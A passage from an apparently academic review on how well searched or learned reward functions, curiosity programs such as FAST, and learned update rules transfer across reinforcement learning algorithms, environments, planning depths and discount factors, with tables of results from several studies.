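Neural networks take longer to train, so Booth and colleagues tested only 107 rewards across algorithms, which experts had written in a separate study. Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning, DDQN, PPO and A2C (another actor-critic algorithm) for 5,000 episodes each.

| Pair of algorithms | $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
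| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

The two actor-critic algorithms agree most and have the same best reward, the task reward itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. In each of the other five pairs, the best rewards differ. The differences may not all come from the update rules, because the algorithms also had different settings and networks, and Q-learning had no network.

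Chance explains some of the disagreement. The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C, averaged over ten runs. Booth and colleagues picked it because of this large gap and ran it another 30 times. The averages were then about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still significant but had shrunk by almost half. Averages over ten runs can evidently be far off, and such errors push rank correlations towards zero even when the true rankings agree. Comparing two sets of ten runs for the same learner would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise.

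#### Rewards tuned by experts

In the separate study, 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters. They tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least when food and water were in neighbouring corners. Booth and colleagues report that 15 of these 22 overfitted their rewards.

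By their formal definition, a reward is overfitted if another reward does worse with the learners used for tuning but better on average over a wider range of learners. In the expert study, they used a simpler criterion and counted an expert as having overfitted if an earlier reward beat the final one by at least 20,000 with DDQN, PPO or A2C under standard settings. They did not check whether the final reward had been better with the expert's own settings, so a reward that was poor for every learner would also count. The 20,000 threshold is only two percent of the million training steps, much less than the change of about 93,000 in the repeated DDQN runs. The computational experiments are stronger evidence of fitting to a learner than the 68 percent figure.

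### How both results can be true

Ferreira and colleagues test whether a transferred reward beats the task reward, while Booth and colleagues mostly test whether it is still among the best rewards for the new learner. A reward that keeps half of the attainable gain over the task reward would pass Ferreira and colleagues' test but fail Booth and colleagues'.

Some of the conflict remains. In Hungry-Thirsty, none of the other 106 rewards beat the task reward with PPO or A2C, so using DDQN's best reward with either algorithm would have brought no gain.

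#### What the reward compensates for

PPO and A2C could already learn from the task reward, so another reward had little to improve. In Cliff Walking, the additive reward without a potential difference gave high values along the shortest path to the goal, information that can help both Q-learning and SARSA. A reward that works by correcting poor initial estimates helps only learners that start with them.

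Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, measured how much tuning the reward could help two algorithms on the same simulated humanoid. With the other settings fixed, searching for better reward weights raised the distance score from 4,196 to 4,464 (6 percent) with PPO and from 3,273 to 5,284 (61 percent) with SAC. The gain from tuning thus depended on the algorithm, though they did not test either algorithm with the weights found for the other.

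They also trained PPO to land a simulated spacecraft with many combinations of one reward weight and one hyperparameter. The best weight for distance to the landing site changed greatly with the hyperparameters, the best weights for speed changed less, and the best weight for tilting hardly changed. The terms of a single reward can therefore differ in how well they transfer.

#### Whether the best policy stays the same

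A potential-based bonus can still suit one learner better than another, because it changes how fast they learn. Its guarantee about the best policy also requires the bonus and the learner to use the same discount factor. If the bonus uses $\gamma$ and the learner uses $\beta$, and the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the bonuses add up to

$$-\Phi(s_0)+(\gamma-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\beta^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

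The second term depends on the route. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta=0.8$ and a potential of 10, each extra step spent in a state adds 1.9 before discounting, which is more than the penalty for a move in Cliff Walking. The agent might then do best by never reaching the goal. Recomputing the bonus with the new learner's discount factor avoids this, so transferring the potential is safer than transferring the finished bonus.

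The hand-written rewards had no such guarantee. One expert chose [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which pays 0.5 for every step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty. When food and water were in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward was to stay in that state. Only 14 of the 30 submitted rewards had the right best policy for every arrangement of food and water. With the other 16, a more capable learner would more reliably learn the wrong behaviour in at least one arrangement.

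#### The size of the numbers

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which policy is best, but it can change how a learner behaves. It does not affect the choices of a learner whose table of Q-values starts at zero, because every estimate also becomes ten times larger and the actions keep the same order. A neural network with a fixed learning rate, however, may receive updates that are too large. When one expert replaced [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] with [−5, 15, 5, 100], the score with DDQN fell from 138,092 to 1,031, though the proportions between the numbers also changed.

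SAC depends on scale for another reason. It maximises the reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, so larger rewards make the bonus less important and reduce exploration. *The Open Ant* (2026), which trained a physical four-legged robot, found that scaling the reward was important for stable learning with SAC. Dierkes and colleagues tuned the scale for SAC on the humanoid, which could explain part of its larger gain. A test that moves a reward to SAC should therefore adjust the reward's scale first, and adjust the task reward's scale in the same way.

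### Varying the learner during the search

A search can favor rewards that work with different learners by scoring each candidate on several of them. Ferreira and colleagues did this for synthetic environments, drawing a new learning rate, batch size, and network width and depth for every agent. Environments found with fixed settings did clearly worse when the test settings varied, and they also transferred less well to Dueling DDQN. Varying the settings did not improve reward networks, so the main experiments on those networks used fixed settings.

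The difference may arise because a reward network keeps the real states, and its additive forms also keep the task reward. A synthetic environment can produce states that happen to suit one group of settings, which gives it more ways to overfit. In both cases, the searches varied only settings and architecture, not the learning algorithm.

Several more recent searches also use only one learning algorithm. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, evolved rewards that help policies cope with changed physics, but trained only with PPO. Each round started from the previous round's best policy, so the final reward had been scored on agents that had already been trained. In *MLREF* (2026), a language model helps write the reward, and the final test trains agents from scratch with PPO.

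*LERO* (2025) tested rewards written by a language model with several algorithms for teams of agents and found that the benefit varied between algorithms. With a version of PPO, the reward improved performance by 33.3 percent in one task. With VDN, which divides credit for the team's result among its members, the reward may have interfered with that division. This variation doesn't necessarily mean that a reward found with one algorithm would fail with another.

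*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) may contain a more direct test. It reports a successful transfer from DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks, to DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. However, Ferreira and colleagues say the same paper does not study transfer.

Cliff Walking would be a good place to try a search that mixes algorithms, because finding one reward network there took about eight minutes. Ferreira and colleagues could have run a search with SARSA alone to measure how much of the attainable gain the original reward kept. A second search, switching at random between SARSA and Q-learning, would have shown whether a reward scored on both algorithms keeps more of that gain.

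## Curiosity programs in environments with new inputs and actions

A reward network for CartPole takes four numbers that describe the cart and the pole, so it can't compute a reward for an agent that observes images. The tests so far changed the goal, the actions or the learner, but nearly all kept the format of the observations. Alet and colleagues changed the format as well. They searched for curiosity programs that build and train their own networks in each environment where they run. The four test environments had different observations from the grid world used in the search, and two also had a different kind of action.

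### A language for reward programs

A program in this language is a set of connected operations that runs once per step. It reads the old state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the new state $s_{t+1}$, and outputs one number, the intrinsic reward $i_t$. The operations include arithmetic, distances between vectors, neural networks, averages and variances, and buffers that store past values. A program can also mark a number as a loss, which gradient descent then reduces by adjusting the program's networks.

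Most of a program's memory comes from these adjustments. One example is random network distillation (RND), a published curiosity method that the language can express. RND passes the new state through two networks with random initial weights, each of which outputs 32 numbers. The distance between the two outputs is both the reward and the loss used to train one of the networks, while the other stays fixed. The trained network learns to match the fixed one in places the agent often visits, so the reward is lower there than in new places. Its weights therefore record where the agent has been, and the program doesn't need a list of visited states.

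The same program can run on different inputs because every value in it has a type. A value can be a real number, a vector of 32 features, a state or an action, and the environment determines what a state or an action is. A network that turns states into features is convolutional when states are images and fully connected when they are lists of numbers. The error of a predicted action is a squared difference if actions are continuous, and a negative log-probability if the agent picks from a fixed set.

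### The search

Alet and colleagues allowed at most seven operations per program and removed many programs without training any agent. To find duplicates, they gave pairs of programs the same random seed and the same made-up experience, then compared the outputs. They also removed programs whose loss a network could minimise without using the data. For example, if the loss is the squared length of a network's output, the network can minimise it by always outputting zero. About 52,000 programs remained.

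They scored these in a grid world where an agent sees an image of a room and can move forward, turn left or turn right. The learner was PPO, as in all their experiments. There was no task reward, and the score was the number of different squares the agent visited in its lifetime. Because the search selected programs for exploration alone, the later tests also changed what counted as success.

To save compute, the search tried the most promising programs first. It predicted each program's score from the scores of the ten most similar programs already tried, measuring similarity by how often programs used each operation. Nine times out of ten it ran the program with the best prediction, and otherwise it ran a random one. It also stopped runs that fell clearly behind the best programs so far. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with actual scores, but that was enough to speed up the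 search. In earlier data, trying half of the programs in this order found 88 percent of the top one percent of programs, while a random order would have found 50 percent.

The search covered 26,000 programs and took 13 GPU-days. Most programs scored about the same, and the differences among them were probably noise. Between 0.5 and 1 percent, or roughly 130 to 260 programs, did clearly better.

### FAST

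The best program uses five operations. Alet and colleagues named it FAST, short for Fast Action-Space Transition. It has one network, $N_\theta$, which takes a state and predicts an action. At each step it computes a reward and then trains the network:

$$i_t=\lVert N_\theta(s_{t+1})-N_\theta(s_t)\rVert,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(N_\theta(s_{t+1}),\,a_t\big).$$

1. The network makes one prediction from the old state and one from the new state.
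2. The agent receives the distance between the two predictions as its intrinsic reward.
3. Gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, reduces the error $\ell$ in predicting the action just taken from the state it led to.

Suppose, for illustration, that the network's scores for forward, left and right are (2, 0, 0) in the old state. Scores of (1.8, 0.1, 0) in the new state give a reward of about 0.22, while scores of (0, 2, 0) give about 2.83. Walking down a corridor earns little, because the network predicts "forward" the whole way. The agent earns more by moving between states where it usually takes different actions. Alet and colleagues point out that this differs from rewarding the agent for changing actions, because the predictions depend on what it has done in similar states before.

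Thirteen of the top 16 programs were variants of FAST, including some that predict the action from the old state. The other three were variants of a program that Alet and colleagues understood only after some analysis. It has a network $r$ with fixed random weights and two trained networks, $f$ and $b$. Training pushes $b(f(s))$ towards $r(s)$, and also teaches $b$ to recover an encoding of the previous state from an encoding of the current one. The reward is

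$$i_t=\lVert b(f(s_{t+1}))-b(f(s_t))\rVert.$$

If $b(f(s))$ matched $r(s)$ exactly, this would be the distance between the random network's encodings of the two states. The agent would then get the most reward for steps that changed its observation a lot.

Both designs reward a difference between successive states, measured by networks that learn during the same lifetime. This differs somewhat from rewarding novelty, because FAST's formula doesn't require the reward to shrink as a place becomes familiar, as it does in RND. An agent that went back and forth between two squares would always reach one by moving left and the other by moving right, so the network would learn to predict different actions in them and the reward would stay high. The reward wouldn't cancel on the way back, as a potential-based bonus would, because a distance is positive in both directions.

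Agents in the grid world evidently explored well despite this, though they had only 2,500 steps in which to settle into such a loop. In Acrobot, a reward for alternating between actions might even help, because the agent has to swing the pendulum back and forth. Alet and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### Mixing curiosity with the task reward

The test environments have task rewards, so the agent needs a rule for combining these with curiosity. Alet and colleagues searched for this rule, the reward combiner, among 2,500 small programs on lunar lander. For the curiosity part they used the best program from a preliminary search, a variant of RND. With $r_t$ as the task reward at step $t$ and $T$ as the length of the lifetime, the winning formula was

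$$\hat r_t=\frac{(1+i_t-t/T)\,i_t+(t/T)\,r_t}{1+i_t}.$$

The two weights in the numerator add up to $1+i_t$, so this is a weighted average. The task reward has weight $w_t=(t/T)/(1+i_t)$ and the intrinsic reward has weight $1-w_t$. For an intrinsic reward of 0.1 and a task reward of 1, the agent receives the following amounts.

| Point in the lifetime | Weight of the task reward | Reward received |
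|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.10 |
| Halfway | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| End | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The agent thus starts with only the curiosity reward and ends almost entirely on the task reward. Because the formula uses the fraction $t/T$, the same schedule works for any lifetime whose length the designer knows in advance.

The schedule works as intended only if the intrinsic reward is small, which Alet and colleagues say is usually the case. With an intrinsic reward of 10, the task reward would have a weight of only 0.09 at the end, and the agent would receive 9.18, nearly all of it for curiosity. A distance between network outputs has no fixed upper limit, so a curiosity program could otherwise work well in a new environment but fail with this combiner because its intrinsic rewards were too large.

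### From a grid world to walking robots

The shift in these tests combines several changes.

| Environment | Observation | Actions | Steps per lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world (search) | Image | Fixed set | 2,500 |
| Lunar lander | List of numbers | Fixed set | 37,500 |
| Acrobot | List of numbers | Fixed set | 50,000 |
| Hopper and ant | List of numbers | Continuous | 500,000 |

Alet and colleagues ran the 2,000 best grid-world programs on lunar lander and Acrobot. They report a good correlation between scores in the grid world and in each new environment, but show it in scatter plots without a coefficient. The lowest significantly good grid-world score was 400, and more than 90 percent of the programs that scored above it also did well in both new environments.

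This is evidence that the best programs transfer, but it would be stronger if the paper reported what share of the programs below 400 also did well. If 60 percent had, the search in the grid world would have added much less than if 10 percent had. The clearly better group had at most about 260 members, so most of the 2,000 programs were outside it. Their order in the grid world was largely chance, so no correlation could be expected among them.

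Each program had only two trials in each of these environments. In Acrobot, runs tended to end at one of two levels of performance. A program with one run at each level appears in the middle of the plot, near −300, where few single runs ended. Two runs are too few to tell whether a program fails half the time or only rarely.

For hopper and ant, Alet and colleagues compared the best 16 programs from the grid world with three published algorithms: RND, inverse features and ensemble disagreement. Inverse features rewards errors in predicting the next state, using features that help predict the agent's actions. Ensemble disagreement rewards states for which several trained networks make different predictions. Four weak baselines replaced the curiosity program with a constant 0, 1 or −1, or with random noise. Performance is the average return over all episodes of a lifetime, and the table gives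 an interval of one standard deviation around the mean for each category.

| Category | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak baselines | −95.3 to −39.9 | 318.5 to 525.0 |
| Programs found by search | 67.5 to 80.0 | 589.2 to 650.6 |
| Published algorithms | 67.4 to 98.8 | 627.7 to 692.6 |

On ant, the programs beat the weak baselines by about 141, five times the standard error of the difference. On hopper, they led by about 198, less than twice the standard error of about 108. The published algorithms averaged slightly higher than the programs on both robots, but the differences were well within the noise. The programs achieved about 94 percent of the published algorithms' gain over the weak baselines on ant and 83 percent on hopper. These calculations use the midpoints of the intervals. The percentages are not shares of the attainable gain, because Alet and colleagues did not repeat the search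 on either robot.

### Gaps in the comparison

The weak baselines don't include an agent trained on the plain task reward. All trials used the combiner, so an agent with a constant intrinsic reward of 0 received $(t/T)\,r_t$, which is almost nothing at first and reaches the full task reward only at the end. A constant of 1 gave the agent a bonus that fell from 1 to 0.5. For a constant of −1, the printed formula divides by zero. The formula appears to come from an operation with absolute values in the denominator, which would give $(1+r_t)/2$ and so turn a constant punishment into a constant bonus. PPO with the full task reward from the first step might have done better than all four weak baselines. The experiment therefore shows that curiosity programs beat uninformative signals under this combiner, but not how much they add to the task reward.

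Hopper and ant are held-out tasks for the complete reward, unlike lunar lander, which was used in choosing the combiner. Acrobot is also a fair test of programs chosen by their grid-world scores, and the programs found by the search did better on it than the published ones. They did better in the grid world too, as expected, since the search was run there.

The table pools results by category, so it doesn't show how individual programs did, and it has no separate figure for FAST. The middle row covers 16 programs with two trials each, but 26 of those 32 runs used variants of one idea, so the programs are closer to two independent designs than to sixteen. The narrow interval on ant applies to the average of this particular group and is weak evidence of what another search would find.

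People also did much of the designing. The language contains the parts from which researchers had built RND and similar methods, including trained networks, networks with frozen random weights, and distances between outputs. Combining these parts well was still not trivial, since about 99 percent of the programs the search tried were no better than average. But guiding the order of the search only made it faster. A random search of half the 52,000 programs would almost certainly have found FAST too, since the probability of missing all 13 of the best FAST variants is about one in 8,000.

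### Why code can move where weights cannot

The reward networks of Zheng and colleagues store what they learned in weights that depend on a fixed number of inputs, each with a fixed meaning. Even if a new environment had the same number of inputs, a weight trained to respond to a key in a particular square would respond to something unrelated, such as the speed of a joint.

FAST transfers only its procedure between environments, not its network weights. The procedure is to predict the action, compare the predictions before and after a step, and reward the difference. The networks start with random weights in every lifetime and learn from that agent's experience. Because the procedure refers to states and actions in general, it is defined in any environment where an agent acts.

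A program transferred without its weights can't carry over facts about a particular environment, such as the need for a key in Key-Box. FAST could lead an agent to a key only as part of general exploration, and its networks have to learn for part of every lifetime before their output is useful. Alet and colleagues suggest transferring the weights too when the input format stays the same.

A program that can run in a new environment may still not be useful there, and four test environments are too few to show how often this happens.

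### Hand-designed bonuses on 60 Atari games

Hand-designed curiosity bonuses are a larger test of the same idea. They are general procedures that train their own networks or statistical models in each environment, and Alet's language can express some of them, including RND and inverse features. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that such bonuses often did no better than simple random exploration outside the game used to tune them. Alet and colleagues cite this result as part of their motivation.

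Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, extended the comparison to 60 games. The learner was always Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, and the bonus had a fixed weight $\beta$:

$$r=r^{\text{task}}+\beta\,r^{\text{int}}.$$

They tuned the settings of each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, and used the same settings in all other games. This tests how well hand-written code with tuned coefficients transfers. The baseline was Rainbow trained on the task reward alone with epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent occasionally acts at random. Besides RND and inverse features, they tested two bonuses based on estimated visit counts. One of these, CTS, uses a statistical model of the screen to estimate how often the agent has seen similar images, and gives a bonus of one over the square root of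 that count.

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and both counting methods reached about 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far more than the baseline. On the six other games with hard exploration and rare rewards, no bonus had a visible advantage, and on Gravitar the baseline was clearly better. Across the whole collection, losses on some games offset gains of about the same size on others. The table gives scores after 50 million frames for five games, chosen here because the methods differ so much on them.

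| Game | Task reward alone | RND | CTS | Inverse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,331 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 5,840 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 | 61 |

CTS nearly quadrupled the score on Seaquest but reduced it almost to zero on Robotank. RND cut the score by two thirds on Chopper Command, where CTS did not lower it. A benefit in one game therefore did not reliably predict a benefit in another, even though the observations were all Atari screens and the learner stayed the same.

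The choice of tuning game explains only part of this. Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five other games. On Seaquest, one of the five, CTS improved further, from 120 percent above the baseline to 140 percent. Neither bonus improved on easy games outside the five.

Another explanation is that Rainbow needed a bonus less. Researchers had classified games as hard because the older DQN failed at them, and Rainbow with random exploration could already score well on some of them. Rainbow also replays important experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus that leads the agent back to it. Taïga and colleagues suggest the replay method as a possible reason but did not test this by removing it.

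The found programs performed about as well on hopper and ant as the published algorithms, but two of those three published algorithms were uneven across Atari. A similar average on two robots is therefore no evidence that FAST would be more reliable on 60 games. Alet's combiner might help, because it reduces the bonus over the lifetime, whereas $\beta$ stayed fixed. An experiment could separate the effect of the program from that of the schedule by running FAST, RND and the task reward alone on the same 60 games, with each bonus tested once with a fixed weight and once with the combiner. It would also test FAST with a learner other than PPO.

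### Rewards written in terms of one environment

A reward written as code can still be tied to one environment. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) evolved small formulas from operations such as addition, cosine and "the smaller of two numbers". Their method, LISR, applies these formulas directly to the variables of one environment. In PixelCopter, a game in which a helicopter avoids blocks, $s_3$ is the distance to the ceiling and $s_4$ is the distance to the next block. In another game, $s_4$ could represent something unrelated. A LISR formula therefore depends on what each variable represents, whereas Alet's language would treat the whole list of variables as a state and let a network learn what matters in it.

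Sheikh and colleagues ran a new search in every environment and never transferred a formula between environments. The formulas evolved alongside their learners. In a population of 50, half trained on evolved rewards and half were policies that evolved according to the total task reward they earned in an episode. All 50 shared their experience, and the result was the best policy from either half. This combination beat evolution alone on three of four simulated bodies. Learners with evolved rewards but no evolving policies did badly on all four bodies, though they reached the maximum score in PixelCopter.

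The formula printed for PixelCopter shows why a fresh learner is an important check. It is short enough to work through by hand, with 22 operations compared with 5,634 parameters in the curiosity networks that Sheikh and colleagues used as a baseline. Its last step takes the smaller of $s_7/10$, where $s_7$ is the action's number, and a flag that equals 1 if two intermediate values are the same and 0 otherwise. When $s_7$ is positive, one of those values is positive and the other is zero or negative, so the flag and the reward are both 0. When $s_7$ is 0, the reward is also 0. If the game numbers its two actions 0 and 1, as is usual, the reward is therefore 0 on every step.

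The paper does not mention this. The printed formula may differ from the one used in training, or the good policies may result more from selection among many learners than from the reward. Training new agents on the frozen formula and comparing them with agents given a constant reward of zero would show which explanation is right.

Language models have since made it easier to write reward code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a task description, and asked it for a reward function. The system trains an agent on each of 16 candidates, then gives the model the best one with a summary of how each reward term changed during training. The model then writes 16 new versions. Each search has five such rounds, and the study ran five searches per environment. Without the summaries, the average normalised score on one group of tasks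 fell by 28.6 percent.

The resulting rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. However, Ma and colleagues searched for each reward on the same task they scored it on, and its code refers to variables such as fingertip positions. Their results show that the search method works for ten kinds of robot, but not that a reward found for one robot would help another.

One experiment in the paper comes close to a transfer test. Ma and colleagues searched for a reward for turning a pen to random orientations with a simulated hand, then used it for spinning the pen through a sequence of orientations. A policy trained on the simpler task first learned to spin the pen for many cycles when it continued training with the same reward. Policies trained from scratch on spinning with the Eureka reward could not complete a single cycle. The reward was useful in the new task only when the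 policy already had the basic skill, so a test that transferred both the reward and the policy would have overstated the reward's usefulness.

How well reward code works also depends on the learner. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently with other algorithms or settings. They trained all final agents with one PPO implementation, using settings for each task that suited the human rewards. MLREF, a later search with a language model, trains agents from scratch in its final test, which at least shows whether an untrained agent can learn from the reward. A held-out task is a stricter test, and a later section examines such a test for a searched reward based on an agent's internal needs.

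### Learned update rules

A network's weights can transfer between very different environments if their inputs mean the same thing in each. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained a network to serve as the update rule of a reinforcement learning algorithm. The training used only toy environments, yet the rule could train agents to a non-trivial level on Atari games.

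DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger version. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns with one shared rule, and a meta-gradient improves the rule according to how well the agents perform. *GREMLIN* (2026), which builds on this method, describes the rule's inputs as actions, rewards and the agent's own predictions. The rule uses these to compute which action probabilities and predictions the agent should move towards. The agent's own network processes the images or joint angles and learns from scratch in every environment, so the rule's weights don't depend on the format of these observations.

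Oh and colleagues trained a rule on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added both collections to the training set, trained a second rule, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set. They report that the rules performed well despite radically different observations and actions, and that performance improved with the number and diversity of training environments. They also used the rules to train agents with many more parameters than those in the search.

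This is a broader test of new inputs and actions than the one for FAST. Alet and colleagues selected the curiosity programs in a single grid world. To improve the search, they propose adding environments and averaging standardised scores, which would penalise programs that only suit small rooms.

But an update rule, unlike an intrinsic reward, replaces the learning algorithm, as the evolved loss of Houthooft and colleagues did, so one can't add it to a Q-learner or a PPO agent as one can with FAST. Alet and colleagues, discussing an earlier learned loss that transferred between lunar lander, hopper and another simulated body, argue that an agent can't explore efficiently with a loss that has no access to states. DiscoRL receives some information about states through the agent's predictions, which may weaken this objection. FAST receives the states themselves, but needs new networks in every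 environment to use them.

DiscoRL still depends on environments that people designed. *GREMLIN* replaced them with sixteen selected environments made from networks with random parameters, and it remains unclear whether longer training in them could produce a competitive rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) involves a different kind of shift, in which the agent's teammate is also learning. The input format can stay the same, but each update to one agent changes the other's experience.

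Few studies compare these approaches directly. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparison between methods for learning reinforcement learning algorithms. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban would suit a direct comparison, because the searches that produced FAST and DiscoRL's rules did not use them. Agents could train in these environments with PPO alone, PPO with RND, PPO with FAST, and DiscoRL, all with the same number of steps and the same amount of tuning.

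## Longer lifetimes and longer horizons

Curiosity programs such as FAST train their own networks during a lifetime, so they need a lifetime long enough for that training to help. Researchers use "horizon" to mean the length of a lifetime, the planning depth (the number of steps a planning agent looks ahead before choosing an action), or the discount factor $\gamma$, which determines how much later rewards count. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35 percent of its value at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 90 percent at 0.99. Researchers can change each of these quantities separately. For example, an agent can live for 200,000 steps and plan only three steps ahead.

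An agent's lifetime, planning depth and discount factor can each change which reward is best. A longer lifetime gives the agent more time to use what it found by exploring, but also more time to discover a flaw in its reward. A deeper planner can find distant food by itself, so it has less need for a reward along the way. A higher discount factor raises the value of small rewards that never stop, relative to one large reward.

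### The same reward under three horizons

Suppose a search has produced an intrinsic reward that replaces the task reward. The agent starts on a square where it earns 0.1 for every step it waits, for as long as it likes. A goal ten steps away pays 5 and ends the episode, and the designer cares only about the goal. The two options are worth

$$V_{\text{loop}}=\frac{0.1}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_{\text{goal}}=5\,\gamma^{9}.$$

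At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting forever is worth 1.0 and the goal about 1.94, so the agent goes to the goal. At 0.99, waiting is worth 10 and the goal about 4.57, so with the same reward the agent stays on its starting square. A search that used 0.9 would have given this reward a good score. The agent goes to the goal only with discount factors between about 0.76 and 0.975. Below 0.76, the goal is so far away that its discounted value is less than the value of waiting.

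Planning depth also matters, and planning one step further can make a successful agent fail. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that replans at every step will wait if it looks nine or fewer steps ahead, because no plan reaches the goal. At a depth of ten, it can reach the goal within the plan only by leaving at once. That is worth 4.57, compared with about 0.96 for ten steps of waiting, so it leaves. At a depth of eleven, it can wait for one step first, and that plan is worth $0.1+0.99\times4.57=4.62$. The agent therefore waits, replans, finds the same answer and never leaves.

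The trap may not show up in a short lifetime. For example, a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1 might already have learned the route to the goal. Its estimate for waiting starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards 4.62 each time it waits, so it takes 43 tries to pass 4.57. If the agent waits only by chance, in 5 percent of its decisions on that square, this takes roughly 800 episodes, so the reward would look good in lifetimes of 200 episodes but bad in lifetimes of 2,000.

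A reward that Sorg and colleagues found for Acrobot has a similar weakness in theory. They searched for a reward that would help a Q-learning agent finish 50 episodes in the fewest steps. The best was approximately $-0.1+h$, where $h$ is the height of the pendulum's tip and the goal is at $h=0.5$. The discount factor was 1, so an agent that could hold the tip between 0.1 and 0.5 would collect reward indefinitely and have no reason to finish. Agents using this reward still finished sooner than agents using the task reward, perhaps because the pendulum has only one motor and is hard to hold still. A stronger motor or a longer lifetime might expose the problem.

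The best evidence on how the discount factor affects real rankings of reward functions comes from the Hungry-Thirsty experiments of Booth and colleagues. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.8 agreed with the ranking at 0.99 barely more often than chance.

### Shallow planning

Sorg and colleagues measured the effect of planning depth in the three-corridor world with the bird and the worm. In this version the bird can always see the worm. It learns a model $\hat T$ of how its actions change the state, and rates each action by the reward it expects over the next $d$ steps:

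$$Q_d(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'\mid s,a)\Big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{b}Q_{d-1}(s',b)\Big],\qquad Q_0=0.$$

From the worst position, the bird has to plan eight steps ahead for its plan to include eating the worm. A bird that plans less deeply often finds no food in any plan, so all actions look equal and it picks one at random. The reward found by search again combined food with a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. Even short plans can earn this bonus, so a bird that follows it moves systematically through the corridors until the worm is close enough to plan for.

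Sorg and colleagues searched for a separate reward at each planning depth from 0 to 9, scoring each candidate by the food eaten in 10,000 steps. They then ran each winner and the task reward for 200,000 steps, with 200 trials each. The searched reward did no better than the task reward at depth 0, where the bird acts at random whatever the reward, or at depths 8 and 9, where the task reward already produces the best behaviour. At the depths in between, it did much better. In some cases a bird with the searched reward did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the task reward.

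These results show that the benefit disappears once the planner is deep enough. Each depth had its own reward search, so the experiments did not test whether a reward found at depth 3 would still help at depth 5. A reward transferred to depth 8 could at best match the task reward, and it would do worse if it made the bird explore the corridors while the worm was in view.

Some rewards should transfer more safely between planning depths. Designers of planning agents often add an estimate of future value, called a leaf-evaluation heuristic, at the last state of each plan. *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011) shows that for many agents, every such heuristic has a reward function that produces equivalent behaviour, but some reward functions have no equivalent heuristic. Potential-based shaping is one way to construct the reward.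 Over a plan of $d$ steps, its bonuses cancel except for the starting potential, which all plans share, and the final term $\gamma^{d}\Phi(s_d)$, so they rank plans exactly as a leaf estimate of $\Phi$ would. This holds at any depth, and the factor $\gamma^d$ reduces the influence of a wrong potential as plans get longer. The recency bonus does not cancel, so a deeper planner adds up more of it.

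A planner can be limited by how many possible futures it simulates, as well as by how far ahead it looks. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) learned a reward bonus for such a planner in Atari games, in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*. A bonus learned with few simulations may help less when the planner can run more.

Even unlimited planning depth does not help if the model is wrong. In another experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the bird's location sensor could not distinguish two squares inside a dark room. With the task reward, the bird kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The reward found by search penalised places where the model had made errors, and the bird learned to walk around the room.

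This experiment included a true transfer test. A second world replaced the dark room with a fan that blew the bird away from the worm, an effect the bird's model also failed to capture. Sorg and colleagues tried each world's reward in the other world. The table gives worms eaten per step.

| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Found in the dark-room world | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
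| Found in the fan world | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |

The reward from the dark-room world kept about 95 percent of the attainable gain in the fan world, and the reward from the fan world kept all of the attainable gain in the dark-room world. Rounding the coefficients made little difference. In both worlds, the planner's model was wrong in one particular place, and the reward steered the planner away from that place. If the bird had received a correct model, the penalty would have had no error to correct, just as the recency bonus added nothing at depth 8.

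### Short and long lives

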